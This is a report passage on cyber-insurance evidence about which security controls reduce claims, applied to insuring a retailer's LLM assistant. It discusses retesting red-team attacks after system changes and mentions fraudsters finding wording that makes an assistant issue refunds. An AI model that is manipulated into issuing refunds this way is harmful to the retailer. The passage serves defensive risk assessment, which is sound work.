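### Changes that should trigger a retest

Repeating the whole red-team test after every edit would be too expensive, so the retailer can save all 640 attempts and have software replay them instead. The payment records will show whether any money moved, so people need to read only the 340 answers about private data and product safety, which takes about 28 hours at five minutes each. People still have to look for new failures, because a replay only finds old ones that have returned.

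| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Replay all saved attempts and commission a new search by human testers |
| Edited system prompt | Replay all saved attempts, and write new ones for any rule that changed |
| New tool, or a higher limit on an existing one | Have human testers attack what the assistant can now do |
| New source of documents | Test it before launch if people outside the company can write to it |
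| New filter or threshold | Replay the attempts that the old filter blocked, and measure recall again |
| New language, app or group of customers | Repeat a sample of attempts by the new route |
| Incident, or a newly published weakness | Test for that weakness within days |
| No known change | Repeat the test at a fixed interval, because attackers' tools improve |

The fixed interval also catches changes that nobody noticed. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, includes repeated testing.

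The retailer shouldn't need 28 hours of checking after correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt. For small edits, it could replay only the nine attempts that once succeeded, 14 times each. Software can run these 126 conversations in minutes, and a person can check them in about ten hours, or less if payment records show whether some of the attempts succeeded.

The outsider relies on the retailer to disclose its changes, but can check those disclosures against the log. If the log shows a new model version on August 3 and the retailer never mentioned it, the outsider should ask why. One omission may be an oversight, but several in one year suggest that nobody at the retailer is tracking whether the red-team report still applies.

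## Which security controls went with fewer cyber claims

The checks described so far can't be used to measure how much a safeguard reduces losses. To do that, an insurer would have to compare many deployers over time, and few have yet made a claim over an LLM. Cyber insurers can already make this comparison for security controls, because thousands of firms have described their controls on a form and some later made a claim.

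Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on computer systems, such as stolen funds, lost business, ransoms, and fees for lawyers and investigators. Premiums came to nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

From 2019, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment, became more frequent and more expensive. Insurers began to refuse firms that lacked certain controls. The Geneva Association (2026) describes an airport that could not get cover, partly because it had weak backup management and no multi-factor authentication (MFA) for remote access. MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app, as well as a password.

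### Marsh's comparison of answers and claims

The insurance broker Marsh has clients fill in a security questionnaire with hundreds of questions. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, compares the answers with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counts incidents that firms reported to their insurers but that caused no insured loss.

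For each control, they calculated

ratio = share of firms without the control that had an incident / share of firms with it that had one.

If 12 percent of firms without a control had an incident and 4 percent of firms with it did, the ratio would be 3. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Control | What the firm said it did | Firms that did it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Used software that enforces standard settings on its systems | 96% | 5.58 |
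| Privileged access management | Controlled who has administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Endpoint monitoring | Ran advanced security software on its computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| Logging and monitoring | Had a team watching for unauthorised access | 88% | 2.19 |
| Patching | Aimed to fix serious software flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Training | Sent staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
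| MFA | Required it for remote logins, administrator accounts and critical data | Not given | 1.44 |

Backups are missing because the analysts studied only controls that should make incidents less frequent, and backups mainly make them less expensive.

The figure for hardening rests on very few firms, since only 4 percent lacked it. Across all industries, 9.6 percent of firms had an incident. If that rate applies here, about 45 percent of firms without hardening had an incident, compared with 8 percent of firms with it. Marsh McLennan does not give the number of firms. In a sample of 1,000, 18 of the 40 firms without hardening would have had an incident, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 3.7 to 8.4. In a sample of 200, it would run from about 2 to 14.

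A high ratio also doesn't make a control a good test for an underwriter. Among 1,000 such firms there would be 96 incidents, and an insurer that refused every firm without hardening would avoid only 18 of them. If it refused every firm without privileged access management, it would avoid about 81 but turn away 650 firms.

The analysts looked at each control separately, but firms with one control tend to have others, so the analysts warn against multiplying the ratios. A firm with both hardening and privileged access management is not 16 times safer than a firm with neither.

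### Eighteen studies of security controls

Woods and Seymour (2024) give the broadest summary of the evidence in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* They looked for studies that linked security controls at real organisations facing real attackers to outcomes that matter to the whole organisation. They searched earlier academic reviews and insurers' white papers, and asked a few practitioners for suggestions. They found 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, which together measured 128 relationships between a control and an outcome.

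The studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour compared rankings rather than effect sizes. The size of a firm's attack surface, meaning all the places an attacker could try to get in, was the best predictor of incidents, followed by the speed of patching. In one study, firms with a single unfixed critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to make a claim.

Part of a company's attack surface comes from its size, which an insurer can charge more for but can't reasonably ask the company to reduce. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security measures explained only another 3 percent.

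Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. For example, almost every firm patches its software eventually, but some take months. They found no evidence to support making particular controls mandatory.

Both authors have worked at Coalition, a cyber insurer whose 2023 claims report is one of the 18 studies, though they declared no conflict of interest. They are somewhat reassured that the results favour routine maintenance over products that security companies sell. But Coalition scans firms' systems from outside, so the finding that visible weaknesses matter most suits its business. The industry studies also had no conventional peer review, and many omit details of their methods.

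### MFA for accounts and for companies

Microsoft's data make MFA look far more effective than Marsh's do. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated how many business accounts attackers broke into between April and September 2022. Specialists at Microsoft examined a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers scaled up the results. Attackers broke into about 1.0071 percent of accounts without MFA and 0.0079 percent of accounts with it, a 99.2 percent reduction. Marsh's ratio of 1.44 amounts to only a 31 percent reduction.

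Patchy roll-out could explain this gap, because an attacker may need only one unprotected account to get into a company. Suppose a company has 500 accounts and attackers break into each one independently, at Microsoft's rates.

| Accounts with MFA | Chance that attackers get into at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 77% | 70% |
| 90% | 42% |
| All | 4% |

Compared with a firm that protected none of its accounts, a firm that protected 77 percent would have a ratio of about 1.4, which is close to Marsh's figure. Real attackers look for unprotected accounts, so the firm's true chances may be worse.

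The firms with the ratio of 1.44 had said they required MFA for all remote logins, so they would have overlooked or misreported any gaps. Such gaps seem common. A board of forensic firms and police convened by NetDiligence (2026), which studies cyber claims, reported that attackers routinely get past weak MFA, especially where text-message codes or older login methods are still active.

Marsh McLennan also favours the roll-out explanation. The three MFA questions had ratios of 1.25 for remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for critical data, while firms that answered yes to all three had a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan takes the 0.85 as a sign that MFA for administrators alone has no discernible effect. But it analysed each question separately, so that figure includes firms that also required MFA everywhere else, and doesn't show what happened to firms that required it only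 for administrators.

Another possible explanation is that Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. Meyer and colleagues cite a Google study in which login checks stopped every automated attack but only 76 percent of targeted ones. But stopping 76 percent would still give a ratio of about 4, so skilled attackers can't explain the whole gap.

Many attacks also begin without a stolen password. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that 38 percent of ransomware incidents among Coalition's customers in 2025 began with a software flaw and 27 percent with stolen login details. If MFA stopped 99 percent of the attacks that used stolen login details and no others, incidents would fall by about 27 percent, so there would be about 1.4 times as many incidents without MFA as with it. This estimate is rough because many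 of these customers presumably had MFA already and would have suffered more password attacks without it.

Finally, Marsh's simple comparison could hide much of the effect. Large firms attract more attacks and may also be more likely to use MFA. In this invented example, MFA halves the risk for small firms and for large ones:

| | Incidents with MFA | Incidents without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 small firms | 15 of 600 (2.5%) | 70 of 1,400 (5%) |
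| 2,000 large firms | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All 4,000 firms | 195 of 2,400 (8.1%) | 110 of 1,600 (6.9%) |

Across all the firms, the ratio is 0.85, as if MFA made incidents more likely. Marsh's ratio for administrator accounts is also 0.85, and combining large and small firms may have hidden the benefit there too. The 2023 report did not separate them.

Microsoft's 99 percent could also be too high, because organisations that require MFA may protect their accounts in other ways. The company was evaluating its own product, too. But Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had tried to use a leaked password, and MFA stopped 98.6 percent of these attempts. That is strong evidence that MFA works at login. The published data don't show how much of the gap comes from incomplete roll-out, attacks that use other entry points, or differences between firms.

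### Confounding by good management

One of the 18 studies, by the security firms Arete and Cyentia, found that 69 percent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of victims without it. MFA can keep attackers out, but it isn't obvious how it would help a firm rebuild its systems after a break-in. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with MFA tend to have better security overall, which helps them recover.

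Good security management would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both whether a firm has a control and its losses. It could also inflate the ratio for hardening, because a firm that lacks something 96 percent of its peers have is probably neglecting other things too.

The same study found no statistical difference in ransom payments between firms with backups and firms without them. But firms that could recover their systems paid in 65 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for firms that could not. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be useless, so an underwriter should ask for the date and result of the last restoration test.

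An insurer can look for confounding by checking claims for a type of loss that the control could not affect. Suppose retailers with output filters make 30 percent fewer claims over false answers from their assistants, but also 20 percent fewer claims over customers slipping on wet floors. Careful management probably accounts for much of the 30 percent difference. The insurer could also compare retailers of similar size, or follow the same retailers before and after they install a filter. A randomised trial would be better still, but none of the 18 studies was randomised.

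Woods and Seymour argue that a correlation is still useful when there is a good technical reason for it. That is a fair argument for patching, because attackers use known flaws to get in.

Insurance data have other gaps. Toh, Wood and Xiong (2023), in *Effective cyber hygiene*, point out that the data cover only insured firms, which may behave differently from the rest. Firms also leave some incidents unreported, and the staff who fill in the forms have to use their judgement. If some firms wrongly say they have a control, they will be counted with the firms that do, and the control will usually look less effective than it is.

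### When almost every firm has the control

By 2025, having a given control was a weaker sign of low risk because more firms had it. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that between Marsh's 2023 and 2025 studies, the share of firms with endpoint monitoring rose from 82 to 91 percent, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 percent. MFA was close to universal, so asking about it no longer distinguished many low-risk firms from high-risk ones.

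Marsh therefore looked more closely at how firms used their controls. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25 percentage points of laptops and workstations with endpoint monitoring went with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach. If those steps compound, a firm that monitors all its computers would be about 27 percent less likely to have a breach than one that monitors a quarter of them. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) explains that firms did even better when the software blocked attacks automatically instead of only raising an alarm.

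Firms with MFA that resists phishing were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than firms with other MFA. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, don't give the user a code that a fake website could capture. This difference is small. If 9.6 percent of firms had incidents, as in the 2023 study, Marsh would need about 8,600 firms in each group for a gap this size to be unlikely to occur by chance. It studied thousands of firms, but the summaries don't include the number in each group.

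Marsh also found that firms that regularly rehearse their response to an attack were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. This is surprising, because the exercises prepare a firm for what happens after a break-in. Marsh thinks they lead firms to improve other controls. That may be right, but firms that find time for rehearsals may just be better managed, as with MFA and ransom payments.

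Despite these doubts, the 2025 results agree with Woods and Seymour that implementation matters. An underwriter would learn more by asking what share of a firm's laptops the monitoring covers, and whether it blocks attacks, than by asking whether the firm has it.

### Insurers' claims reports in 2026

Two large insurers' reports from 2026 point to remote access as a weakness. Many companies let staff connect from home through a virtual private network (VPN). Help Net Security reports that Coalition's customers with a VPN login page exposed to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as those without one. Customers with exposed remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer from elsewhere, were three to eight times as likely to make a claim.

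At-Bay, another cyber insurer, similarly found in its 2024 claims that firms running a VPN on their own equipment were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with a cloud VPN or no VPN. These comparisons may share some of Marsh's problems, since firms with their own VPN equipment may be larger or have older systems. But the technical explanation is convincing, because attackers can find these devices by scanning the internet.

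Some other figures are harder to interpret because they describe only victims. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that in At-Bay's 2025 claims, 73 percent of ransomware attacks with a known entry point came through a VPN. That percentage doesn't show how dangerous a VPN is unless the reader also knows how many firms have one.

The same article reports that every victim of the Akira ransomware group that kept its files from being locked had a professional team monitoring its systems day and night. It doesn't say how many victims escaped this way or what share of all Akira victims had such a team, so the pattern could be due to chance. If 60 percent of all victims had monitoring and it made no difference, the chance that every victim that escaped had it would be 36 percent with two escapes and less than 1 percent with ten.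 At-Bay also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Backups probably reduce ransomware losses, but the averages reported for Coalition and At-Bay don't show by how much. The average ransomware loss among Coalition's customers fell by 19 percent to $262,000 in 2025, which Help Net Security attributes to successful recovery from backups. At-Bay's average rose by 16 percent to $508,000 in the same year. Neither figure compares firms that had working backups with firms that didn't.

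Total claims also cannot show whether controls work. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as they were five years ago, despite spending more on security. Attacks may have increased faster than defences improved, so the controls could still have prevented many incidents.

### The searchlight effect

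Researchers tend to study the controls they can measure most easily, which Woods and Seymour call the searchlight effect. Many studies cover the settings of companies' public web and mail servers because anyone can scan them. Few cover who can use administrator accounts or whether backups work, since researchers need the company's cooperation to find out. A control near the bottom of a ranking, or missing from it, may be effective but little studied.

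The bias is less serious for attacks from the internet, because attackers see much the same things as a scanner does. It could be worse for LLM deployments, because an insurer can easily question a retailer's public assistant but can't see from outside how carefully supervisors approve refunds. If insurers study only what they can test through the chat window, they may gather plenty of evidence about filters and very little about human escalation.

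### Predicting claims from outside scans

In *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that 32 of 34 insurers used scan data, 23 of them in underwriting. Using scans by the security ratings company Bitsight, the broker trained a statistical model on 70 percent of its data and tested it on the rest.

The scans identified the worst fifth of firms well but barely distinguished among the rest. Firms with excellent visible security made about as many claims as firms with good visible security. Most of the scan data added nothing to the predictions once the model had the few most useful measures. Five scanning companies often disagreed about how risky the same firm was.

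A year of scans predicted claims better than one scan on the day the policy began, because it showed whether a firm habitually left flaws unfixed.

Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) was a later, larger study, covering 62,000 firms and more than 1,000 claims. When its model used only scan data, the fifth of firms it rated worst were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the fifth it rated best. The ratio rose to 6.93 when the model also used each firm's revenue, industry, location and policy limit. Revenue was still the best single predictor, followed by the firm's number of internet addresses.

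Some of the useful predictors could not plausibly cause a break-in. Firms were more likely to make a claim if Bitsight's staff, rather than software, had checked which computers belonged to them. The model also predicted more claims for firms with a particular email security product that was visible from outside. Gallagher Re suspects that the product was visible because it was set up incorrectly. An insurer that thought the product itself caused the extra claims might advise its customers to remove a useful defence.

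Gallagher Re estimates that an insurer could cut its loss ratio (claims paid and reserved divided by premiums earned) by about 16 percent, for example from 60 percent to about 50 percent, by dropping the worst fifth of firms. The insurer would benefit even if those firms had just as many break-ins as before. To learn whether a control prevents break-ins, the insurer would have to follow firms that adopt it and compare them with similar firms that don't.

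## Whether cyber insurers' requirements reduced losses

An insurer may achieve little by requiring a control, even one that prevents break-ins. Some firms would have adopted it anyway, while others adopt it badly or only say that they have it. An underwriter who plans to require safeguards for LLM deployments needs to know how much difference the requirement itself makes.

### From a demand to fewer losses

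A requirement reduces losses only if the insurer demands the control and acts on firms' answers, firms adopt the control properly because of the demand, and the control prevents losses or makes them smaller.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms. Those with working MFA have a 7 percent chance of an incident each year and the others have a 10 percent chance, which is roughly the gap Marsh found. At first 600 firms have MFA, and the insurer sees 82 incidents a year. It then requires MFA, and the other 400 firms all report having it. Of these, 150 were about to introduce it anyway, 150 introduce it properly because of the requirement, and 100 leave gaps that make it useless.

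Incidents fall from 82 to 73. Without the requirement there would have been 77 or 78, so it prevented only four or five, although the insurer might credit it with all nine. If attacks also happened to fall by a fifth that year, there would be about 58 incidents. The requirement would then have prevented fewer than four, but the insurer could claim to have prevented 24.

### Weak demands before the ransomware surge

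In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Schwarcz and Wolff write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the government hoped insurers would use claims data to find the most effective controls, then charge less to firms that adopted them.

In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) checked expectations like these against the evidence. They interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London and drew on earlier studies of application forms, pricing formulas and claims.

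Insurers asked about security, but not in much depth. One of the earlier studies found that application forms collected only rudimentary information about a firm's technical systems. Brokers for larger clients often arranged a meeting or call instead of having them fill in a form, and some of the underwriters' questions went unanswered.

Insurers gave small firms short forms for a different reason. In a discussion reported in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020), 12 insurance professionals said that there were too many small applicants to assess each one closely and that long forms put applicants off. But a claims specialist warned that "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you".

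Discounts for good security were small or absent. The underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed judged an applicant's security as a whole and could not price individual controls. Insurers left information security out of 45 percent of the pricing formulas they had filed with US regulators. Most controls also cost far more than they could save in premiums.

Policies rarely required firms to maintain their security after buying cover. Woods and Moore suggest that brokers are one reason. Brokers sent applicants to the insurers with the easiest application process. They also usually earned a percentage of the premium, so they gained more by negotiating broad cover with few obligations than by negotiating a low price. The payment card industry avoided this problem by writing one security standard and ensuring every provider enforced it. Insurers that agreed on a common standard this way would probably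 break competition law.

Woods and Moore consider the help that insurers provide after a break-in to be the success of cyber insurance. All nine underwriters believed that services such as legal advice reduced losses. This is only the insurers' opinion, but it is plausible because insurers pay for the damage and so have a direct interest in limiting it.

Nine interviews in one market are a small sample, and much of the other evidence predates the surge in ransomware. That older evidence shows that insurers' requirements used to be weak, which helps explain why insurers were unprepared for the surge.

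### Tighter requirements and the surveys that credit them

After the surge, insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many policyholders, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Insurers also became stricter about security. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) writes that cyber insurers now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint monitoring.

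The evidence that firms adopted controls because insurers demanded them comes mostly from surveys. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites three such surveys.

| Survey | What firms reported | What the company behind it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea, 2024 | 96% bought at least one security product before an insurer approved their cover | Security software |
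| Sophos, 2024 | 76% invested more in security in order to apply for cover | Security products and services |
| At-Bay, 2024 | More than 70% called cyber cover important or critical and reported spending more on security | Cyber insurance and security services |

All three companies profit if firms believe that insurance and security spending go together. The Delinea and At-Bay results also don't show why firms spent the money, because a firm may buy a security product shortly before it gets insurance for other reasons. The Sophos result is better evidence because it concerns firms' reasons. But none of the three figures shows whether firms set the products up properly or would have bought them a year later anyway.

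Insurance professionals have disputed some of this research. A news article based on Delinea's 2025 report, which drew on a survey of more than 750 security leaders, said that cyber insurance was becoming more expensive. In Assured Intelligence's *Delinea Report Claims Cyber Insurance Premiums Soar and Controls Tighten* (2025), cyber insurance specialists wrote that they were "staggered" by how little of the report matched their experience. Premiums at the broker Lockton fell by 11 percent that year, according to WatersTechnology's *Cyber insurance premiums dropped unexpectedly in 2025*.

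Pain and Romanosky also present case studies of firms that improved their security with an insurer's help. In one, a veterinary medicine company with immature controls introduced better monitoring and limits on administrator accounts. An executive at Resilience, a cyber insurer, supplied the cases, which appear under a heading that calls them successes. They show that an insurer can change a firm's behaviour, but not how often this happens.

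Together, the surveys and case studies make it likely that insurers' demands caused some firms to buy security products sooner. They provide almost no evidence about whether those firms adopted the products properly.

### Ning's study of a broker's records

Dingchen Ning, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, studied how insurers used the information they had. His 2025 study, which he summarises in Pain and Romanosky's report, used data from one of the largest insurance brokers. Ning combined records of US firms' cyber policies from 2019 to 2022 with the firms' past incidents and with scores from companies that assess firms' security from outside.

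The broker's questionnaire also asked firms to assess their own security, and Ning could use it to separate firms that intended to apply for insurance from firms that obtained it. For this part he used only 2021 and 2022, when the answers were most complete. Insurers were raising premiums sharply in those years, so if they were selecting applicants strictly, the data should show it.

Firms were more likely to plan to apply for cover if they had suffered an incident or if their outside score had fallen. Ning found that a firm's self-reported score significantly predicted whether it obtained cover, but its outside score and size did not. Outside scores also had no meaningful influence on premiums. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping the amount of cover, especially for large firms.

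Insurers acted on security, but they relied mainly on what applicants told them. A firm with MFA on 77 percent of its accounts could give the same answer as a firm with MFA on all of them. This gave firms a reason to adopt controls at least well enough to answer yes. Schneier (2019), in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, quotes a warning that policyholders may start "optimising the metric rather than minimising risk".

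Ning's results come from one broker's clients, and a factor that isn't statistically significant may still have some effect. Ning adds that the insurers with access to outside scores are mostly large. Vendors sometimes revise a score after an incident, which makes it look more useful than it was to an underwriter at the time. Insurers may also rely more on outside data now, since most of those in Gallagher Re's 2023 report already used scans in underwriting.

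Ning found no evidence of moral hazard, as firms that bought insurance did not go on to have worse scores or more incidents. Theory often predicts moral hazard. In the model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insurance usually makes firms do less to prevent a breach but more to limit the damage afterwards.

Ning's result could mean that insurance had little effect on how careful firms were, or that it made them less careful and insurers' requirements made up the difference. In the second case, the requirements worked, but only by undoing harm that the insurance had caused.

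### Why a falling loss ratio proves little

An insurer's loss ratio depends on its prices as well as its losses, so a falling ratio does not by itself show that stricter requirements worked, although insurers sometimes cite it as evidence. An insurer that pays 70 in claims on premiums of 100 has a loss ratio of 70 percent. If it raises premiums to 160 and still pays 70, the ratio falls to 44 percent, although its customers are no safer.

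This is close to what happened in the United States. The premiums and policy counts in the table below come from NAIC for 2019 to 2024 and from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) for 2025. The last column divides premiums by policy counts.

| Year | Premiums | Policies | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
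| 2020 | $2.77 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.80 billion | 3.75 million | $1,280 |
| 2022 | $7.24 billion | 3.91 million | $1,850 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |
| 2025 | $7.5 billion | 4.7 million | $1,600 |

AM Best, a company that rates insurers' finances, reported that the loss ratio for standalone cyber policies improved from 66 percent in 2021 to 43 percent in 2022. The ratio for cyber cover packaged with other insurance improved from 66 to 48 percent (*US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022*).

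The average premium per policy rose by 45 percent between those two years. If losses per policy had stayed the same, a loss ratio of 66 percent would have fallen to about 46 percent, between the two figures for 2022. Higher premiums could therefore account for the whole improvement. This calculation is rough, because a loss ratio uses premiums earned during the year instead of premiums written, and some firms may have paid more because they bought more cover.

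AM Best credited the improvement to higher prices, tighter underwriting and fewer ransomware attacks. All three happened at about the same time, so the market's totals can't show how much each contributed.

The loss ratio has since risen again, to 53.0 percent in 2025. That was 4.3 points higher than the year before and the first time it had passed 50 percent since the ransomware surge. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims Hit Loss* (2026) reports that prices fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row. Claims by third parties, such as customers whose data a firm had lost, rose by 30 percent in 2025. Neither the rise in the ratio nor its earlier fall proves by itself whether security controls worked.

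The mix of insured firms has also changed. An AM Best analyst quoted in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* says large companies with sophisticated security have moved some or all of their cyber risk to captives, insurers that they own. NAIC's figures exclude captives. If the safest firms leave, the average loss per firm in the data rises even if no firm's security gets worse.

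The number of claims is a better measure because it doesn't depend on prices. US insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024, almost 40 percent more than in 2023, while the number of policies stayed the same. So claims per 100 policies rose from about 0.8 to 1.1, when most of the controls insurers demand were already common. But only about a quarter of closed claims led to a payment. The NAIC also changed its reporting form that year, which may have affected the count.

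Claim sizes look more favourable. The average ransom paid by US clients of the broker Aon fell by 77 percent in 2024, according to NAIC, which credits better controls and negotiation. Insurance Business' *Insurers continue to boost cybersecurity oversight and investment* reports that the severity of claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025 because larger companies had invested in security. Both explanations are plausible, but neither figure compares firms that faced an insurer's demands with similar firms that didn't.

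### The search for a comparison group

Nobody appears to have published a clean causal estimate of how much cyber insurers' requirements reduced losses. Several comparisons come closer to one than loss ratios do, but each has a serious weakness.

Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) finds that enterprises with standalone cyber policies have fewer breaches. Insurers may have made those firms safer, but they also refuse some firms with poor security, so the insured group would look safer even if no firm had changed anything. Ning found that riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance, which would make the insured group look less safe.

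The British government promotes Cyber Essentials, its certificate for five basic security controls, by saying that certified organisations make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. That would mean organisations without the certificate make 12.5 times as many claims, a ratio more than twice the highest Marsh found for any single control. Five controls together may well do more than one, but good management and differences in size or industry could explain much of the gap.

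Researchers could make a better comparison using the British government contracts that require the certificate. They could take firms that got certified only to win such a contract, and compare the change in their claims after certification with the change over the same period at similar firms that did not need the certificate. The difference would be close to the effect of an insurer's requirement, because the certified firms also adopted the controls to satisfy somebody else.

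Vulnerability alerts are another promising subject for study. Many insurers now scan their customers' systems during the policy term and email them about dangerous flaws. Pain and Romanosky describe insurers warning policyholders in March 2024 about a flaw in Citrix software and explaining how to fix it. If a firm installs the fix the day after an alert, the insurer has better evidence that the alert caused the change than a yearly form could provide.

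Insurers' security alerts can be wrong. Coalition warned the security consultancy Shostack + Associates, which it insured at the time, about a serious flaw called Log4Shell. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, the firm replied that it probably didn't have the flaw, and Coalition agreed a week later. An insurer that counted this as a flaw fixed after an alert would overstate its influence.

An insurer could measure the effect of its alerts with a small experiment. It would email every customer whose systems had a given flaw, so that all were warned, and also phone a randomly chosen half of them. If the customers it phoned fixed the flaw sooner and made fewer claims, the difference would be due to either the calls or chance. Insurers could have tested their MFA requirement in a similar way during the ransomware surge by imposing it on a random half of their customers six months before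 the rest.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurers

Without a causal estimate, researchers disagree about what to expect from AI insurance. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, expect insurers to help AI companies pay for harm without doing much to prevent it. They base this on four problems that cyber insurers had.

Insurers lacked data because most firms did not have to report attacks, and past claims were a poor guide to future ones because criminals changed their methods. Insurers also struggled to assess applicants, since a form can't easily show that a company encrypts its data badly or has forgotten to turn on MFA for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security saved little or nothing.

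Insurers also didn't know which controls to demand. Even after a claim, an insurer may not find out which controls were in place, because the lawyers it supplies sometimes don't want anyone to write them down in case the record helps a plaintiff. Finally, thousands of firms rely on the same few software and cloud companies, so a failure at one of those companies could cause more losses than insurers can pay.

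Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI and think some will be worse. They prefer laws that require companies to report incidents and test their systems.

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is strongest against premium discounts. Ning's data support that part, since outside security scores made no meaningful difference to what firms paid. The argument is weaker against requirements, because a firm that can't get insurance without MFA has a good reason to adopt it, even if the premium depends only on revenue. Schwarcz and Wolff respond that insurers struggle to make sure firms implement such requirements properly. Part of that problem is verification, which better tests could improve. Their conclusion that insurers did little to improve security also lacks a comparison group, as does the insurers' claim that they did a lot.

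### Trout's reply

Cristian Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm under the right conditions. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price and cover AI risk, so he has an interest in that conclusion. He says that he completed the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs moral hazard against insurers' efforts to prevent losses. Harm falls only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

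Suppose a system that monitors for suspicious refunds costs the retailer $8,000 a year and prevents $12,000 in losses. Without insurance, the retailer buys it. If an insurance policy would pay $9,000 of those losses, the system saves the retailer only $3,000, so the retailer cancels it. A 10 percent discount on a $10,000 premium for using the system raises the savings to $4,000, which is still less than the system costs. If the insurer refuses to cover the retailer without the system, the retailer may buy it again. The requirement would then bring the system back, but losses would be no lower than before the retailer had insurance.

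An insurer can reduce harm below that level only by correcting some other reason for carelessness. One reason, which Trout discusses, is that a firm can't lose more than it owns. A small shop with $100,000 in assets has little financial reason to guard against a $2 million injury claim, but an insurer that would have to pay the claim has a strong one. Firms may also underestimate rare disasters or neglect safety while racing a competitor.

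Trout answers several of Schwarcz and Wolff's points. Cyber insurers no longer depend only on yearly forms, because they can scan their customers' systems continuously. A lack of past claims matters less for AI, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. Even if premiums depend only on a company's size and activity, they still rise when the company takes on more risk by doing more.

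If the retailer's premium depended on the number of conversations its assistant handled, the premium would rise with use but would be the same whether or not the refund limit worked.

Trout also writes that after employers became clearly liable for injuries at work, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Technology and working practices also improved in that period, so this example has the same weakness as the loss ratios. He has better evidence that insurers can judge an unfamiliar risk. Nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which was about the right order of magnitude, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

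Even if Trout is right, his argument only modestly supports requirements on ordinary deployers. He focuses mainly on companies that develop the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risks. He thinks insurers can do much less to reduce small risks and accidents caused by products, because market forces already give firms a reason to be careful. The retailer loses money on every false refund and may lose a customer after every false answer. An insurer can help more with rare, expensive harm, such as an injury from a heater that the assistant wrongly called safe.

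### LLM errors that involve no attacker

Some of cyber insurers' experience applies directly to LLM deployments. A fraudster who finds wording that gets a retailer's LLM to issue refunds behaves much like a hacker who finds a software flaw, and will look for new wording once the retailer blocks the first. As in cyber insurance, last year's claims may be a poor guide to future losses of this kind.

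But many LLM losses happen without an attacker, such as when an outdated index leads the assistant to give the wrong return period. These errors should be easier to predict than attacks, because an insurer can sample answers and measure the error rate before anyone makes a claim. Cyber insurers have no equally good way to estimate how often criminals will attack a firm next year.

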